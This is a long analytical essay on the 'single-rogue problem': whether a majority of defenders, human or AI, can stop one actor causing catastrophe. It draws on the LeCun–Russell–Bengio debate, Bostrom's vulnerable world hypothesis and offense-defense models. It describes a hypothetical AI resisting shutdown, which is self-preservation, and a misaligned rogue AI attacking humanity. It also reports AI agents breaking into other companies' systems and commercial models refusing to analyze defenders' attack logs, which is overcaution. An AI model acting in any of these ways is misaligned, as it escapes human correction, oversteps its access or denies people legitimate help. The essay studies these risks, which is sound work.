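# Offense dominance and the single-rogue problem: can a majority of defenders prevent a catastrophe that one actor can cause?

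## Why a majority of defenders may not be enough

The single-rogue problem is the possibility that one actor could cause a catastrophe however many others oppose that actor. It arises with any destructive technology that a small group or a lone person could use cheaply, and an engineered pandemic is the standard example. Some AI developers and researchers expect well-behaved AI systems and their users to outnumber the dangerous ones and keep them in check. Critics cite the single-rogue problem in response, arguing that a majority offers little protection against an attacker who needs to succeed only once and whose damage nobody can undo.

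A rogue is an actor, human or AI, that attempts catastrophic harm against the will of nearly everyone else. An AI rogue would be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. An AI that faithfully carries out a terrorist's orders is not misaligned in this sense, because it does what its user wants, so the rogue is the terrorist. A defender majority exists when most people, AI systems and resources are on the side opposing the rogue. The offense-defense balance is how difficult or expensive it is to attack compared with defending. It can be assessed only for a particular target and kind of harm, since a country that is well placed to stop a column of tanks may be badly placed to stop a virus.

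### The claim that good AI will police bad AI

Sam Altman made the optimistic argument when he co-founded OpenAI in 2015. In remarks that Elektor Magazine quoted, he said humanity copes with bad people because most people are good and together can contain the rest. He thought it far more likely that many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor than that a single AI would be far more powerful than everything else.

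A more combative version came out of a Facebook exchange in September 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published an article in *Scientific American* arguing that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. The computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that the danger requires no such drive. A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it cannot fetch coffee once it is off. His example illustrates instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to acquire the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation.

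Most of LeCun's five answers to Russell concern the design of the machine, whose builders would include safeguards in its objective and add new ones when something went wrong. His fifth answer applies even if the builders fail. He wrote that a second machine, designed only to neutralize the first, "will win every time" if it has similar computing resources, because specialized machines always beat general ones. Zador suggested protector robots, at least as well armed as the coffee robots, whose only purpose would be to stop other robots from killing humans. Their existence would make an attack riskier for the attacker. Russell found this terrifying. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio took him to mean that the protectors would carry weapons and could themselves turn out to be misaligned. LeCun answered that such systems would be more like the police than the military, with jurisdiction over AI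 systems, not people.

LeCun described a duel in which the defender knows which machine it has to stop and the two sides have comparable means. He offered no evidence for his rule that specialists always beat generalists, and the rule does not cover a machine that avoids its opponent and attacks people by some other route. Another of his five answers supports the opposite conclusion. He argued that clever machines would remain vulnerable to physical attack, because a virus can kill a person despite being far less intelligent. He meant this as reassurance about machines, but the other side worries about the same possibility, that an attacker can kill people without being smarter than they are.

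Developers of an open-weight AI model publish the numerical values it learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Some supporters of open models argue that if everyone had a powerful AI, the good AIs would defeat the bad ones because there are more good people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, based his 2024 argument for open models more on resources than on the number of good people. Time reported that he expected governments and institutions with more computing power to check bad actors with less, as long as everyone had access to similar generations of models. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a US policy specialist quoted by Time, replied that not all large actors are benevolent.

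The newest statement, also Zuckerberg's, is *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), which proposes a philosophy with "balance of power as the foundation of safety". It compares a world in which only one litigant has a superintelligent lawyer, and wins even when wrong, with a world in which everyone has one and the courts deliver better justice. The Free Press Journal's *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Lays Out Vision For 'Personal Superintelligence'* reports that he extended the comparison to cybersecurity. He also argues that the alternative, concentrated control, is worse because he expects it to serve everyone else badly. Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* quotes his view that no "singular benevolent superintelligence" exists.

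Zuckerberg also supports measures that don't depend on defenders outnumbering attackers. On biological weapons, he favored combining wide access to AI with tighter regulation of the physical production of harmful materials, as The Free Press Journal reported. He also proposed that leading laboratories share unfinished models with the government so that officials can harden critical infrastructure. Both measures would work against a rogue whose AI is as good as anyone else's.

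The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* describes an example from that summer that supporters of open models can cite. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyze the attack logs. Closed commercial tools, including Anthropic's Claude Opus, treated the logs as potentially malicious, so the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could run on its own machines. Defenders are therefore worse off without capable AI that they can use for defense. But the help came after the break-in had succeeded, and Hugging Face could recover from the attack.

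Anthony Aguirre, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, drew a different lesson from the year's incidents, in which AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies. He asked how Meta or anyone else could control something far smarter and faster than its makers (Fortune, 2026). He doubts whether the good AIs would be good at all, but the single-rogue objection can be made even if they are.

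### The objection in its published forms

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Bengio found several flaws in the "more good people" argument. One is that an owner's goodwill does not guarantee that the owner's AI will behave morally, a point close to Aguirre's. Another is that even if most AIs are good, it is not at all certain that they would defeat a minority of rogue ones, or that defenders would find countermeasures in time. Bengio wrote that the outcome depends on the offense-defense balance, and he asked readers to think about lethal first strikes.

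Bengio argues that a rogue has an advantage because it chooses the weapon. Defenders have to prepare for any form of attack, while the rogue can choose one that strongly favors the attacker. His main example is a bioweapon, which the attacker can develop in secret and release all at once. The harm then grows exponentially while the defenders are only starting to look for a cure. In LeCun's duel, the defending machine faces its opponent from the start, but defenders against a bioweapon may learn that they have an opponent only when people fall ill, and they can't make up the lost time by having more AIs than the attacker.

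Bengio also explained why people have rarely released pathogens in war. Attackers cannot be sure that a pathogen will spare them, and because pathogens mutate, even a cure prepared in advance may stop working. An AI intent on eliminating humanity would not need to worry about being infected.

A year earlier, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio had agreed that a large and diverse set of safe AIs of comparable intelligence should help to counter a rogue one, through tasks such as pathogen detection and cybersecurity. But he thought defenders would probably need safe AI in the first place, and he would not trust such a defense alone. He worried most that someone would find an algorithmic improvement that suddenly yields an AI far more capable than all existing ones.

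That concession puts Bengio closer to his opponents than the tone of the debate suggests. LeCun assumed similar computing resources, Zuckerberg similar generations of models, and Bengio comparable intelligence. These conditions are nearly the same, and a large lead for the rogue would undermine all three versions of the optimistic argument. The single-rogue objection applies even without such a lead, because a rogue whose AI is no better than anyone else's, or who has no AI, could still win by choosing an attack that is much easier to carry out than to stop.

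Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had made a broader case before either of Bengio's essays. He wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) argued that powerful good AGIs would in many scenarios fail to protect the world against bad ones. One reason is an imbalance between offense and defense. Another is that defenders may lack resources or may not trust their good AGIs enough to let them act, in which case even a majority could not use its strength.

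Byrnes doubted that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would close the gap. He also considered forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, or leaving the defense to friendly AGIs that humans could no longer correct, but he thought people were unlikely to take such drastic steps. His pessimism is therefore partly political, and a reader who expects governments to trust and fund defensive AI has less reason to share it.

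The objection does not depend on misaligned AI. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* supposes that researchers solve alignment and every AGI does what its owner intends. If nobody then stops these systems from spreading, more and more owners will have AGIs that can improve themselves, possibly until one owner causes a disaster. In the 2019 thread, Bengio had asked how anyone could guarantee that no single person would unleash a dangerous AI through stupidity or greed. LeCun argued there that existential threats have to be explicitly designed as such, but a person who wants mass destruction would be trying to design one.

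### The objection as eight premises

Bengio came near to a formal statement in the *FAQ*, where he asked readers to put their own probabilities on four claims, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such an AI to do something catastrophic.
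- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: even then, existing defensive measures will protect humanity from catastrophe.

He combined them into an approximate risk:

risk ≈ P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

If B and C are independent, the square bracket is the chance that at least one of them happens. Suppose, for illustration, that P(A) is 0.8 and that P(B) and P(C) are both 0.5. The bracket is then 0.75, and the chance that a dangerous AI is at large is 0.6. The risk of catastrophe is 6 percent if defenses hold nine times in ten and 30 percent if they hold half the time.

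Nearly everything that a defender majority could do is packed into P(D), and two people who disagree about that one number may disagree for quite different reasons. One may think that attackers will give up in fear, the other that vaccines will arrive in time. The objection is easier to examine when it is split into separate premises, stated here for any rogue, with or without AI:

1. A technology exists, or will exist, with which a small actor can cause a catastrophe. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a broader claim of this kind.)
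2. The defenders' greater numbers do not cancel the attacker's advantage. A thousand extra guards at the front gate do not protect an unlocked back door. How often real attacks are like this depends on the offense-defense balance, which theorists measure in more than one way.
3. Over many actors and many attempts, one success becomes likely, even if each single attempt will probably fail.
4. Some actors are both willing to cause a catastrophe and able to do it.
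5. Those actors are not deterred, either by the threat of retaliation or by the prospect of failure.
6. Nobody catches them while they are preparing.
7. Nobody contains the attack in time, before it reaches the point at which no available response can prevent the catastrophe.
8. Protection already in place does not limit the damage to something less than a catastrophe.

Premises 4 to 8 cover a single attack, from intention to aftermath, and premise 3 extends the argument to all the attacks that anyone might try. The strongest form of the objection depends on every premise on the list.

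If premise 1 is false, there is no single-rogue problem to solve. If any one of premises 2 to 8 is false, a majority of defenders can do something useful. If numbers do count against the attack, recruiting more defenders is worth the expense. If success stays unlikely even over many attempts, defenders can work to keep attempts rare and each one unlikely to succeed. They may be able to keep dangerous means away from the few people who would use them, or make those people expect failure or punishment. If preparation leaves traces, more people looking will find more of them. If an attack takes weeks to become irreversible, a large and well-supplied response can stop it before then, and if protective equipment works without warning, a rich majority can install it beforehand.

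A premise may also be partly false. If defenders catch nine plots in ten, for example, they still need containment or existing protection to work against the tenth.

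## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) is the best-known case for taking premise 1 seriously. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, gray balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Humanity has not yet drawn a black ball, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful technology policy.

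### Easy nukes

Bostrom imagines a different history of nuclear weapons to show what a black ball might be like. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, on which both reactors and bombs depend. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large and costly industry can produce. Bostrom supposes that Szilard had instead found a way to make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

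Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists in other countries would have made the discovery on their own. No one could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world either. Bostrom expects that nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, the survivors live under strict surveillance, without glass or electricity. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can build a bomb.

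Physicists now know that no such device works. But in 1933 nobody knew how hard it would be to build a bomb, and the difficulty came from physical facts that people had no control over.

### The hypothesis and its terms

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, it holds that if technology keeps developing, people will at some point acquire capabilities with which civilization will almost certainly be devastated. The only way to avoid this is to move far enough away from what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features:

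- Limited preventive policing. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts, even acts that more than 99 percent of the population strongly opposes.
- Limited global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

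The first feature already includes a very large majority of defenders. Bostrom claims that opposition from 99 percent of the population gives little protection if those people cannot stop the rest.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade. Today 15 percent would be about 1.2 billion people. That is more than twice the share of the population killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15 percent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when harm would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in policing and government.

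He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1 ("easy nukes"): a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely.
- Type-2a ("safe first strike"): powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do it.
- Type-2b ("worse global warming"): a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about 3.
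- Type-0 ("surprising strangelets"): a technology has a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm cause devastation by accident. In the example, a physics experiment converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Bostrom considers this extremely improbable, but he recalls that the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons when scientists had calculated 6.

Type-1 is the type relevant to the single-rogue problem. In Type-2b most people contribute to the damage, and in Type-0 nobody intends any. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no small group ever acquired the means of mass destruction. The hypothesis could also be false while the single-rogue problem remained serious, because it requires devastation to be *extremely* likely. Few people would consider a technology safe if it gave one rogue a 10 percent chance of killing billions over the next century, but that probability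 would not meet the hypothesis's standard.

### Many attackers or one

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. The more destructive a single use is, the less easy it has to be. Bostrom illustrates this with three imaginary cases:

| Scenario | What an attack takes | What one success yields | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
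| Very easy nukes | Anyone at all, an afternoon at the kitchen sink | A portable thermonuclear bomb | Definitely |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | One bulky bomb of a few kilotons | Perhaps not quite |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people, one year | A biological agent that kills billions from a single release | Yes |

The second and third cases require the same effort and differ only in the damage they cause. With moderately easy nukes, most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded terrorist organization would become much more dangerous. With moderately easy bio-doom, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably end within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. He notes that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons.

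Very easy nukes and bio-doom are both Type-1 vulnerabilities, but only bio-doom is a single-rogue problem in the strict sense, because one small group does all the damage. With very easy nukes, civilization falls because hundreds of people each destroy a city, without needing to coordinate or even know of one another. A person who can build a hydrogen bomb at home still cannot easily build hundreds of them and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught.

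A rough calculation shows how much the distinction matters to defenders. Bostrom finds it plausible, though he gives no data, that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that nobody can deter. In a world of eight billion, that would mean at least 8,000 people. If each of them tried to destroy a city of five million and defenders stopped 99 attempts in every 100, eighty cities would be lost, with 400 million people. That would be the worst disaster in history, but it is 5 percent of humanity, a third of Bostrom's threshold for deaths (this calculation does not cover his economic threshold). Every further improvement in the defense would save more cities. If each of the 8,000 instead tried to release an agent that kills billions, stopping 99 in 100 would still leave eighty successes, and even stopping 7,999 would not prevent the catastrophe.

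The second calculation overstates the number of attempts, since bio-doom requires five people who share the aim and keep working at it for a year. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a reply in press at the journal that published Bostrom's article, Ćirković thinks that even Type-1 attacks probably require some minimum number of coordinated actors. He does not say what the minimum is, however, and a minimum of five would not help much.

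Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual by persuading would-be destroyers to change their minds would reduce Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers devastation would take. He suggests treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. For example, a technology that lets an average person kill at least a million people might as easily let that person kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number of attackers required lies between half the residual's original size and all of it. On a logarithmic scale, that range covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the possibilities span four orders of magnitude, the chance that the required number falls in that range is 0.3 ÷ 4, or about 7.5 percent.

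Bostrom makes an exception for the first years of a new technology, when perhaps only specialists in a certain kind of laboratory can use it. Screening a few thousand specialists is feasible, and it could give time for other measures before the technology becomes easy enough for everyone else to use.

### Ways to stabilize a vulnerable world

A vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed. Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize it:

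1. Restrict technological development.
2. Change people's motives, so that no large population with the usual human range of motives remains.
3. Establish extremely effective preventive policing.
4. Establish effective global governance.

Bostrom expects little from the first two. Stopping all invention would be close to impossible and would itself be a catastrophe. But he favors slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, a policy he calls differential technological development.

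For Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom relies mainly on policing. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. Software examines the recordings in real time and passes suspicious ones to officers, who can send a drone or a police unit. If the system cost about $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of world GDP. Global governance is needed because a single state that refused to monitor its population could harbor the group that would cause the catastrophe. Bostrom also thinks the system would have to be in place beforehand, since it would take many years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before an attack.

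Bostrom calls the tag's name intentionally Orwellian, and he acknowledges that a surveillance system could protect a despot and that a captured world government might never lose power. He concludes that the hypothesis is one reason to strengthen these capacities, but he does not say whether other considerations outweigh it. He also suggests more modest steps, such as background checks in certain laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers.

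Bostrom leaves protective technology off the list because he deals with it separately. He says a vulnerability closes when people can affordably keep the dangerous technology from doing unacceptable damage. If no such protection is possible, the world stays vulnerable unless people lose the ability to carry out the attack.

### Objections to the remedies

Many critics have attacked the remedies rather than the hypothesis. Bostrom says almost nothing about the downsides of stronger governance, on the ground that they are well known. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this in a blog post titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), arguing that a writer who looks for unfamiliar benefits of governance in the distant future should look equally hard for unfamiliar harms. He also cited the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law". In his view, someone who reasons from an extreme and unlikely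 scenario in which the world needs more government has to weigh it against equally extreme scenarios in which it needs less, and nobody knows how to do that well.

Writing from the standpoint of security studies, Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, regard Bostrom's article as the most dramatic example of where uncritical security thinking can lead, in this case to surveillance of the whole planet. In their usage, a threat implies a direct chain of events leading to harm, whereas a risk concerns the conditions that make future harm possible. Governments reserve emergency powers for threats. If they also use those powers against risks, the emergency has no natural end and anyone might become a suspect. Hobson and Corry credit Cremer and Kemp, two researchers on existential risk, with noticing this problem in Bostrom's argument. They also ask who would get to speak for "humanity",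 and they fear that a global security elite would pursue its own interests in humanity's name.

Ćirković thinks that Hobson and Corry partly misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures become more repressive only in proportion to the threat. But he also worries that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed list of people and that oppression may add to it. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Gradually expanding surveillance could therefore create some of the attackers it is meant to catch. He supports this with the novel and with scholarship on totalitarianism, but has no figures for how many people surveillance would radicalize. By Bostrom's logarithmic reasoning, moderate growth in the residual would add little risk, just as halving it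 would remove little. The effect would matter most if the residual were now close to empty.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, also dislikes Bostrom's panopticon but doesn't give up on surveillance. He asks whether people could design a system that detects catastrophic plots, with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty and privacy. He doesn't offer a design, but he is encouraged that most existing systems have had little outside oversight, because this suggests that nobody has tried very hard to build a better one.

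None of these objections bears on whether a black ball exists. If one does and the remedies are as bad as the critics fear, the single-rogue problem is harder to solve than Bostrom thought.

### Does the urn contain a black ball?

Hanson acknowledged that Bostrom does not claim the world is vulnerable now. But he also questioned the claim, made by many people in technology, that guns, poisons, germs and computer hacking let small groups do more and more damage. He had yet to see a data series that showed such a trend. He quoted the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who asserted in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, a researcher on catastrophic risk, who had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about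 equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage done by small actors.

This is good evidence against a steady rise. A commenter under Hanson's post pointed out that the cost comparison overlooks theft, since thieves do not pay for the weapons they steal. The more important limitation is that Bostrom's black ball would cause a sudden jump rather than a steady rise. In the easy-nukes scenario, a graph of the damage done by small actors would have looked flat until the day the method became known.

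Another argument for optimism is that if easy catastrophes were possible, one would have happened already. People have said this of ice-nine, an imaginary form of ice that freezes any water it touches. If it could exist, it would have formed by chance long ago, and nobody would be alive today. Nielsen finds the argument reasonable up to a point. But he points out that water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have tried only a minute fraction of them. Someone who understands water well could go straight to the dangerous arrangements instead of searching at random. Nielsen does not think ice-nine is likely, but he argues that past survival is weak evidence against the possibility of weapons that people could discover only by understanding something new.

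Nielsen calls such weapons "recipes for ruin", meaning simple, easily executed and immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. He imagines a planet whose inhabitants live beside one without suspecting it. The planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary flames. Yet burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so one intense spark with a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. Nielsen has made only a few basic checks of the chemistry. If the chemistry works, the example shows that such worlds are possible, but it gives little evidence of how likely Earth is to be one.

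The opposite view, which Nielsen calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its end nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. He writes that he implicitly believed this for most of his life. He now thinks many technologists treat it as obvious without arguing for it, and that the past century of science should make people seriously consider that it is wrong.

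Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look more random than it is. Engineers develop technologies step by step from neighboring ones, so researchers should be able to map possible technologies, identify the black balls and avoid them. He compares the task to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to a driver but routine to a mechanic. However, mechanics learn from seeing many cars break down, and nobody has seen a black ball. A rogue could also use a good map to find one. Bostrom noted that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information.

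### What could count as evidence

The hypothesis is hard to test because it covers every technology anyone might invent. Scientists can sometimes show that a particular technology is not a black ball. During the Manhattan Project they calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. But no number of such results would show that the rest of the urn is safe. Centuries of survival would not refute the hypothesis either, since a black ball could still be drawn later. If civilization survived after adopting strict surveillance, its survival would not show whether the surveillance had been necessary.

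Even proof that no black ball exists might not be enough. Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), argues that harmless technologies could bring about a collapse by accumulating, which he proposes as a fifth type of vulnerability. If a system needs all of its N components, and component *i* fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the probability that the system fails is

1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

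If a hundred components each independently have a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 63 percent. Manheim grants that engineers can design systems to tolerate failures, as they have with computer networks, but he expects the pursuit of efficiency to work against this. His scenario involves no rogue, so it could make the vulnerable world hypothesis true without supporting premise 1.

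Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen agrees that nobody can test it in the usual way but thinks knowledge can make it more or less plausible. People could hardly have predicted fire, nuclear weapons or pandemics before they encountered them, and he takes this as a reason for caution. This is modest evidence, because it shows that nature can produce destructive surprises but not that any of them will be cheap enough for five people to use.

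Premise 1 is easier to investigate, since it needs only one technology that a small actor could use. For any candidate, researchers can ask how many people an attack would take, how skilled they would have to be, how long they would need and how many others would die. Bostrom stipulated the answers in his "moderately easy bio-doom" scenario and did not claim that any known agent fits them. The answers can change while the technology stays the same. Nielsen points out that whether a pathogen causes a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can respond to it, and that fire is much less dangerous in a city with fire-retardant materials and a fire brigade.

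## What offense dominance means and when numbers help the defender

Premise 2 is that the defenders' greater numbers do not cancel the attacker's advantage. Testing it requires a way to measure that advantage. Strategists have proposed several since the 1970s, mostly for wars between states, and some apply poorly to a single rogue.

### How strategists measure the balance

The political scientist Robert Jervis framed the debate in a 1978 article on the security dilemma, the problem that a state's efforts to protect itself may make its neighbors less safe. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack, and whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike or to wait. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann argued in 1998 that the gain from striking first is separate from the offense-defense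 balance. They defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found hidden assumptions in such definitions. For example, the theorist Sean Lynn-Jones wrote that if a state must spend $3 million to defeat a rival that spends $1 million, the balance is 3:1. This implies that $6 million would be just enough to defeat a rival that spends $2 million, which need not be true. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can walk around it. Extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but makes it far more than twice as effective. Glaser and Kaufmann avoided this mistake by tying their ratio to a particular level of defensive spending, but they still treated success as either certain or impossible.

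Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore start from a contest success function, which economists use to study conflict. It gives the success S that an attacker can expect for any combination of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D:

E[S] = F(A, D)

They derive two measures from it, and higher values of either favor the attacker:

- Ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment with which the attacker can expect a chosen level of success S\*. In symbols, it is D ÷ min{A : F(A, D) = S\*}.
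- Success-from-a-ratio is the success an attacker can expect when the defender invests R\* times as much, or F(D/R\*, D).

Success-from-a-ratio suits the single-rogue problem because R\* can stand for the size of the defender majority. Premise 2 then means that the attacker's expected success stays high even when R\* is very large.

Whether offense dominates depends on how analysts measure investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow it to be measured in money, military capability or the sacrifice each side makes by its own reckoning. A suicidal attacker may invest little by any of these measures, even the last, while a state that spends billions on protection gives up things its citizens wanted.

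Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, doubts that anyone can usefully define a single offense-defense balance, even for computer networks. People use the term for the cost of attacks, the damage they do, the leverage they give a weak country over a strong one, and the inconvenience of remembering many passwords. Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. One argument for defense is that defenders outnumber attackers, and one for offense is that attackers need to succeed only once. Both can be true of the same network, so neither is enough to show which side has the advantage.

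### A model in which investment helps first one side, then the other

Garfinkel and Dafoe wanted to know what happens to the balance when both sides invest more in the same proportion. They began with a ground invasion, which they simplified as follows:

1. The front has N points where the attacker might strike. Neither side can usefully put a force larger than M at one point, because troops packed more densely get in each other's way and make an easy target for artillery.
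2. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come and spreads its force evenly, with D/N at each point.
3. The attacker masses the maximum force M at as many points as it can fill.
4. Defenders fight from behind cover, so the attacker needs more than B times their strength at a point to break through. A traditional rule of thumb puts B at 3. The attacker's losses at the point are B times the defending force, and whatever remains gets through.

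If aᵢ is the attacking force at point *i*, the total force that breaks through is

E[S] = Σ max(0, aᵢ − B × min(M, D/N))

Their other model concerns zero days, which are software flaws that the software's developers and users do not know about. A system contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average. An attacker acquires a zero day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed, so the expected number is

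E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate the invasion model with ten points, a maximum force of 1 at each and B equal to 2, and the software model with ten flaws. Their formulas then give these results when both sides invest equally:

| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Zero days the attacker acquires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
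| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With one unit each, the invader masses everything at a single point, where the defender has a tenth of a unit, and loses 0.2 while getting 0.8 through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, and even the densest attack fails. In the software model, two searchers who have each found one of ten flaws have probably found different ones, but their finds overlap more as they find more, until both have all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

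They see the same logic in the Second World War. France fortified much of its eastern border with the Maginot Line but did not extend it along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap. In 1944 Germany had to spread its troops along the coast because it did not know where the Allies would land. The landings were still difficult, and Sword Beach became congested. With much larger forces on both sides, Germany could have defended every plausible landing site more easily.

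The models rest on strong assumptions. In the invasion model, all points are alike and no reinforcements arrive during a battle. In the software model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and nobody introduces new flaws during the search. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to each model's assumptions, and that defenders do better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws. But both models describe a single round of conflict. The software model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, although in practice someone has to write a patch and every user has to install it.

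The pattern does not occur everywhere. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- Local defense superiority: an attack on a fully covered point achieves almost nothing.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point with too little cover.
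- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole succeeds to a meaningful degree if it succeeds at one point, and fails if it fails at all of them.

Missile defense probably fails the saturation condition, because interceptors miss and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of them. Suppose the defender fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 percent chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get through. If both sides grow tenfold, from four missiles and eight interceptors to forty and eighty, the average number that get through rises from one to ten. More investment on both sides therefore keeps favoring the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might do better, because drones can hover around a target and take on several attackers in turn.

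They expect AI to matter partly because it multiplies the drones an army can deploy and the software flaws a searcher can find. These increases would help attackers at first and defenders later, if defenders ever find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers add new ones. Nobody has shown in general how far off that point is. The computer scientist Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, and a later RAND study gave his view some support. If he is right, defenders have not yet reached that point, and much of their work repairs flaws that no attacker would have used.

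### What changes when only the defenders grow

A defender majority differs from an arms race in which both sides grow together, because the rogue stays small while the defenders multiply. The same formulas can be used to calculate the effect of adding defenders.

In the invasion model, a small attacker who concentrates on one point fails if the defenders outnumber it by at least N ÷ B. If B is 2, a majority of five to one is enough to defend ten points, but a thousand points require five hundred to one. In software, if a system has 1,000 flaws and the attacker can find ten while the defenders can find 900, the attacker will still find, on average, one flaw that the defenders missed (a zero day), even though they have ninety times its resources. A majority does best against a single missile, since ten interceptors, each with an even chance of hitting it, would let it through only about once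 in a thousand attempts if their misses were independent.

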